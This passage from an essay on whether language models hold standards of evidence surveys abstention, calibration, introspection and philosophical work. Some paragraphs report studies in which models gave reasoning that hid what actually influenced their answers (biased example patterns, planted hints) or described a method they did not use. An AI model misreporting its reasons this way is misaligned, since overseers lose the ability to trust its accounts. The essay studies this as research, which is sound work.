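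The withdrawal measure is also unreliable for models that make few mistakes. Sonnet's largest difference was 93 points, on a set of 88 questions about quantities. It got 97.7% of them right, so only two answers were wrong. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones would produce that result. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, the difference would have been 43 points. A longer test with harder questions would better show which models can detect their own errors.

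*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* uses 3,000 questions chosen because the models shouldn't know the answers. The questions are about people or things that don't exist, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, or a value missing from a supplied document. The paper's Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer.

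The 14 models in the main analysis scored from 0.31 to 0.81, though nearly all could find a fact stated in a document. Models that showed more restraint were not reliably better calibrated. If one accurate estimate of confidence governed both the decision to answer and the confidence a model states, we might expect restraint and calibration to go together. But with 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Two models with equally good estimates could also differ in restraint because they apply different thresholds.

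### "I have enough evidence now"

A model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the first option was always right. The models tended to choose the first option on new questions, but they justified their choices with arguments about the content and almost never mentioned the pattern.

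Reasoning traces also don't always report what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

An explanation can also describe a method that the model didn't use. The Anthropic tracing showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

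These experiments suggest at least three reasons why a sentence such as "I have enough evidence now" could appear in a trace, though none of them examined such a sentence. It could reflect an internal comparison of the evidence with a standard, it could itself help to end the search, or it could be a common way to introduce a conclusion when the model is already about to answer. Kumaran's results make the third possibility a serious one, since stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

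Researchers could test these explanations by editing the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. An experimenter could similarly replace the sentence about evidence with "I still need the maintenance records." If the agent then requests the records, the sentence affects the decision.

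That wouldn't show that the model is justified in writing that it has enough evidence. To test that, the experimenter would remove the decisive record, as in the tests on accident files, and check whether the model still writes that it has enough. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it acts on the statement but makes it at the wrong time. It could also judge the evidence correctly and then not act on its judgment. The reasoning models given problems with a missing number usually expressed the right doubt within a few steps, then answered anyway.

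## Can a system trained to predict text hold a standard at all?

A critic could accept all of these experimental results and still deny that a language model holds a standard of evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc, December 2025) makes a sweeping case for this view, describing a model's reply as a random walk through possible texts, one token at a time. The procedure doesn't treat true continuations differently from false ones, so a conclusion is only where the walk ends. A person can notice that she doesn't know and hold back, but a model "must always produce an output". The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and users feel they know something that nobody has judged.

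### Which of these claims can an experiment contradict?

Some of the paper's claims are about what models contain or do, so experiments can test them. For example, the paper says that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that "I'm not sure" is only a phrase with no signal of confidence behind it. But changing the internal states of Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed whether they answered, so "entirely" is too strong for these models, even if those states track correctness only roughly.

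A language model must always produce tokens, but it can use them to decline to answer. GPT-5-mini did this for most of the questions in SimpleQA, just as a nurse might tell a parent "I don't know."

However, according to the paper, Epistemia persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated, so no behaviour could contradict the diagnosis. The paper recommends testing whether models ask for missing information and refuse when they should, but by its own account even a perfect score would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

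This doesn't make the claim false, since a program that had only stored the right decisions would also behave perfectly. But if behaviour can't settle the question, the claim needs evidence about what happens inside models, and the paper relies heavily on how developers build and train them.

Part of the claim is that users receive a finished answer without judging it themselves. They often do, but so does a nurse who looks up a dose in a reference book. We don't mind, because the book's editors weighed the evidence for her. So we still need to know whether anything weighs the evidence when a model produces an answer.

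### From the training goal to the mechanism

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's initial training in token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. This inference leaves out post-training, which rewards other things, and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured eyes because they helped animals leave offspring, but a description of eyes that mentioned only reproduction would omit that they see.

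Training a network to predict text can give it an internal state that tracks something the text never shows. A good example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed the activity for one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

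Training on prediction could in principle also favour a mechanism that weighs evidence. Suppose a network has to predict the last page of accident reports, some of which name a cause while others leave it undetermined. It would predict better if it could tell from the evidence whether a report will name a cause, so training would favour any mechanism that did this. But training would also favour a simpler clue, such as the name of the agency, wherever that worked nearly as well.

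Othello-GPT may have taken some shortcuts too. Later work that Millière and Buckner describe suggests it uses a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent method. A language model might similarly have one habit for drug doses and another for aircraft accidents, with no general standard behind them. That would fit with how weak the evidence is that training on one kind of investigation carries over to another.

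*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a more mathematical version of the denial. A language model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a limited length of text, so it can be described as a Markov chain, a process where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state. For a model, the state is the text it can currently read. Højer argues that when a model seems to follow a rule of logic, it is reproducing a regularity in its training data, and that nothing in its training goal guarantees it will follow the rule next time.

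Højer proposes to measure how reliable such regularities are. His method compares a prompt with a rewording that has the same logic, and finds the largest gap between the probabilities that the model gives to any set of continuations. If that gap never exceeds a small number ε, the model is approximately stable under rewording. Moon's results suggest that the gap can be large. A model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of a rule and 10% with another, so if we count only whether it abstained, ε is at least 0.25. Højer hasn't yet reported measurements, and plans to start with small networks trained on artificial texts whose logic the experimenter controls.

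A system can be a Markov chain and still hold a standard of evidence. Wald's coin test is a Markov chain because when heads lead by three, the next toss makes the lead four or two, regardless of how the lead reached three. The test is also a random walk, and its conclusion depends only on where the walk ends. It still applies a strict standard, limiting each kind of error to about 5%. A person wrote that standard into the test, whereas a model would have to acquire one in training. Other Markov chains have no standard at all, so we can find out whether a model has acquired one only by studying it.

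Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that models have no standards either. People accept an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable, and a study that Millière and Buckner cite found that language models do the same. If this inconsistency ruled out standards in models, it would rule them out in people too. It is better evidence that a standard is unreliable, and models may be much less reliable than people in this respect.

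### A state that does the job

On the functional view, a system has a standard of evidence if something in it sets how much support a conclusion needs, and changing that thing changes when the system reaches a conclusion. This can be a pattern of activity in a brain, a set of weights or a number in a program.

An obvious objection to the functional view is that it is too easy to satisfy. A smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast because its designers thought missing a fire was far worse than a false alarm. Its threshold is sensible, but it seems odd to say that the alarm holds a standard of evidence. A defender of the functional view can treat the alarm as a very simple case and reserve the term "epistemic regulation" for systems that do more, such as applying a standard to many kinds of conclusion and changing it when an error would do more harm.

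Millière and Buckner discuss the distinction between computations that work only for particular contents and those that work for any content. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may only have learned that phrase. Similarly, a model that abstains because a question mentions medicine may only have learned to abstain on medical questions. A model that could compare any estimate of its evidence with any threshold would have something closer to a general standard.

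The functional view also has to explain how a standard could be the wrong one for a system to have. One answer is that a state has a job if evolution or training selected it for doing that job, and the state fails when it doesn't do that job. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Are Language Models Rational?* to ask whether rules of rationality apply to language models. A toaster isn't irrational, because such rules don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because a false belief is defective and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. But imagining something false, such as that you are a chef when you aren't, is not a defect.

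They argue that a model with only pre-training is like the toaster in this respect. Its internal states work properly if they help to predict text, including false text, so a false state that predicts well isn't defective. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a second function, and then the rules apply. They accept that this link to truth is imperfect, because human graders reward answers they believe are true.

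By the same reasoning, training that scores a wrong answer no worse than an abstention selects for guessing. The model may then hold a standard of evidence in the functional sense, but one that lets it answer however weak its evidence is. When it makes something up, it is following the faulty standard that training selected for.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model with contradictory beliefs may be failing to be rational or succeeding at learning from contradictory texts. Similarly, a model that names the cause of an accident too early could be misjudging the evidence, or it could be accurately imitating people who write confidently about accidents. To tell these explanations apart, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on texts whose consistency researchers control.

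### Is a degree of belief enough?

To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, as(p), and disagree, ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether a certain dose is safe. It gives a total probability of 0.45 to answers like "yes", 0.15 to answers like "no", and 0.40 to answers like "ask a pharmacist". Its credence that the dose is safe is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

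Credences should also be consistent with each other. If the model's credence that the dose is safe is 0.75, its credence that the dose is not safe should be 0.25. Suppose it is 0.45 instead. We can measure the error by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false) and adding the results. The model's error is 0.265 if the dose is safe and 0.865 if it isn't. Lowering both credences by 0.1, to 0.65 and 0.35, reduces the errors to 0.245 and 0.845. The second pair is more accurate whether or not the dose is safe, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be consistent.

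But a consistent model could still have a poor standard of evidence. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 don't determine whether the model should tell a parent that the dose is safe. The formula is meant to measure belief, so it leaves out the 0.40 probability of "ask a pharmacist". That probability is the most interesting part for epistemic regulation because it measures how readily the model leaves the question open.

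Millière and Buckner report an argument that no current method reliably measures how confident a model is in a claim, partly because the probability it assigns to a word is not the same as its confidence in a claim. They also describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that rules for changing one's beliefs in response to evidence apply to models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. If they are right, it would make little sense to ask whether a model has enough evidence. Their doubt seems too strong for agents. When an agent requests the record of an engine test and reads it, the record serves much the same purpose as it does for an investigator who never saw the aircraft. The agent may respond badly to the record, but that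 wouldn't show that the record isn't evidence for it.

The experiments on confidence don't yet show that a model has a standard in the functional sense, because a model could estimate how likely an answer is to be right without setting how much support the answer needs. To find a standard, researchers would have to identify a state that differs between a quiz question and a question about a drug dose even when the model is equally confident about both. They would then change that state and check whether the model required more or less support while its confidence stayed the same. The closest existing result may be that telling a model to play a role changes its willingness to answer much more than its knowledge.

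### Answering for a standard

On the normative view, even a state like that would not be enough, because holding a standard means being committed to it and answerable for it. A smoke alarm has no such commitment, so nobody blames it for going off when someone burns toast. A nurse who writes "dose verified" vouches for the dose. A parent can ask for her reasons, the hospital can discipline her if she had none, and she should change her standard if someone shows her that it is a bad one.

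*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) develops a view of this kind from Peirce's theory of inquiry and the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's account of knowledge. Sellars thought that crediting someone with knowledge means placing her in a "space of reasons", where she must be able to justify what she claims. The paper argues that a model's outputs are not knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. It accepts that models are good at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but reserves reflective control for people.

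Experiments could test part of this. To test resistance to revision, a researcher could give a model a good objection to its conclusion in one conversation and an equally polite but bad one in another. A model that responds to reasons would change its conclusion only after the good objection. To test whether a model revises its standards, the researcher could explain that a rule requiring 99% certainty makes children wait hours for mild painkillers, then see whether the model relaxes the rule for those drugs and keeps it for dangerous ones.

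Even a model that passed would not normally retain a correction as the nurse can. If she learns on Monday that her rule is too strict, she can still apply the better rule on Friday. A model's weights normally stay the same during a conversation, so the correction is lost afterwards unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Hofweber and colleagues regard such retraining as something that happens to the model, not as the model responding to reasons.

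Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, doubts that there is anyone in a language model to hold commitments or examine them. The argument concerns introspection, which Zakharova thinks requires a subject that persists while it examines its own states. But different parts of a model, in different data centres, may process successive steps of one conversation. A model that writes "I was unsure, but now I'm convinced" doesn't show that it is introspecting, since a novelist can put the same words in a character's diary.

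This objection is a serious reason not to take a model's statements about itself at face value, but a weaker reason to doubt that a standard can persist. Nurses on a ward change every shift, and the standard for a patient's care continues because each nurse reads the chart. An agent's notes could connect its turns in the same way. Zakharova could reply that the chart works because each nurse who reads it is a subject. That is true, but the chart's content may be what keeps the standard the same.

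Zakharova also argues that introspection rules out one kind of mistake. If the nurse feels unsure, she can't be right that someone feels unsure but wrong about who it is. A model that judges its own uncertainty by reading its text could make this mistake, because the same text would support the same judgment about another model.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computing or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The models could appear to meet a looser definition of introspection while failing this one.

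The Maxwise program caught far more incomplete maths problems by counting models' expressions of doubt than the models did by abstaining. By this measure, some models may be worse than an outside observer at reporting that they lack evidence. The comparison covers the models' decisions rather than their reports, and a model might detect that a problem is incomplete without abstaining. Still, someone who wanted to know whether a problem was solvable would have learned more from the program than from the models' final answers.

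In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further and argue that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection, because a model may be matching patterns in surface cues. This seems right, and it is a reason to look inside the network. But it doesn't follow that a model needs introspection to have a standard, since Nour didn't need it to judge her host.

### People also misreport their reasons

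A false account of one's reasons doesn't prove that one has no standard, since most people have standards and still sometimes give false accounts. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After the experimenter brushed against a cord and set it swinging, most people found the solution within 45 seconds, which was to swing one of the cords. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when asked how they had solved the problem.

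People could easily make the same mistake about why they stop. Ackerman's students accepted lower confidence the longer they worked, but a student who gave up after a minute might well say she had thought of a good answer. A tired nurse might stop checking because her shift was ending and sincerely say she was satisfied.

So we can't reject a model's standard just because its explanation is wrong, unless we also reject the nurse's. But we also shouldn't accept the model's explanation just because people sometimes explain themselves badly. For both nurses and models, seeing what changes the decision is better evidence than the explanation. We also have years of experience of how nurses behave when nobody is watching, and we have no such record for a new model.

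Millière and Buckner describe a normative view of reasoning that has a similar requirement. On this view, a person reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. A model without beliefs would not meet this requirement. But many philosophers think it is too strict, because it would exclude animals and much of people's unconscious reasoning.

### Does it matter who bears the loss?

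*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* also objects that models face no consequences for a wrong answer, whereas human judgments are serious partly because errors can damage a person's livelihood or relationships.

But the nurse weighs the child again mainly because a wrong dose could harm the child. In the formula for the threshold, λ measures how bad an error is, whether or not it harms the person who answers. Sometimes we even insist that the person deciding have no stake in the outcome. A court would dismiss a juror who stood to lose money if the defendant went free, because she might convict on too little evidence.

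One reply is that the juror has no stake in the verdict but still cares about justice and can be punished for taking a bribe. Such motives help when nobody is checking. A model needs a substitute for them, and training can supply one only if it rewards the right decisions in enough different cases. Stakes also matter for responsibility. A model can't compensate a family or lose a licence, so somebody else must answer for its mistakes.

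Whether a model responds to the user's stakes matters more to the decision than whether it has stakes of its own. Ten models barely reacted when the penalty rose a thousandfold, and this is a stronger reason to doubt their standards than the fact that they would never have felt the penalty.

### A standard shared with users and institutions

On the distributed view, regulation belongs to the whole arrangement of model, prompt, program, user and institution, so the standard may not lie in the model alone. Similarly, a nurse who needs to know how much paracetamol is safe relies on a reference book that her hospital chose, and that book is based on trials she has never read.

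In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) describes how groups share the work of justification, with some people understanding why a claim is true and others accepting it because they have good reason to trust the source. Hila thinks models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but don't themselves understand the justification. If people stop trying to understand it because the model is usually right, fewer of them will be able to catch its mistakes. Hila recommends rules for individual users, for institutions and, where necessary, in law.

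A more accurate model could lead to more errors overall if the people checking it come to trust it too much. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in 2% of cases and nurses catch 90% of its errors, so 0.2% of patients get a wrong dose. A new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the nurses trust it more and catch only 45% of its errors, so 0.55% of patients get a wrong dose. A hospital could test this part of the worry about Epistemia by measuring how often its staff catch errors before and after a model improves.

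*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* proposes to keep reflective control with people and to design the model as a partner that supports inquiry without claiming authority. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, would instead divide the work between people and a new "epistemic regulator". They treat the relationship between person and model as the thing to improve. On the human side, they want prompts that show uncertainty and conflict, along with a record of how the person reached a decision. On the model's side, they propose an Epistemic Control Loop, which runs alongside the model without changing its weights:

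1. It uses patterns in the network's activity to estimate whether the model is recalling a dose or guessing it.
2. It looks for signs of instability, such as different doses in several sampled answers.
3. If the signs are strong, it makes the model slow down, for example by checking its answer or spending more computation on it.
4. It stores earlier conclusions that seemed stable and flags a later one that contradicts them without a good reason.

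This closely resembles the loop of monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens described in people. But in April 2026 it was still a concept. Rosenbacke and colleagues had reported no test of it and hadn't yet released the paper with the technical details. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the signals it depends on, which may differ between models and tasks.

Researchers have tested simpler regulators that do parts of the same job, such as DEER, Maxwise, and Moon's external threshold. These helped, but Moon's threshold did worse than always abstaining when the test questions were more obscure than those used to adjust it. A control loop could easily have the same problem if signs of instability in medical questions differ from those in legal ones. Its memory could also do harm if the model's first confident conclusion was wrong, because the loop might treat a justified correction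 as a sign of instability.

If such a loop worked, the combined system would have a standard on the functional and distributed views, even if the model alone didn't. Defenders of the case for Epistemia wouldn't change their minds, because they regard search tools and added memory as partial remedies that don't give a model beliefs or make it accountable. On the normative view, the standard would belong to the people who chose how unstable an answer may be before the loop intervenes, and a parent whose child received the wrong dose could ask them to explain that choice.
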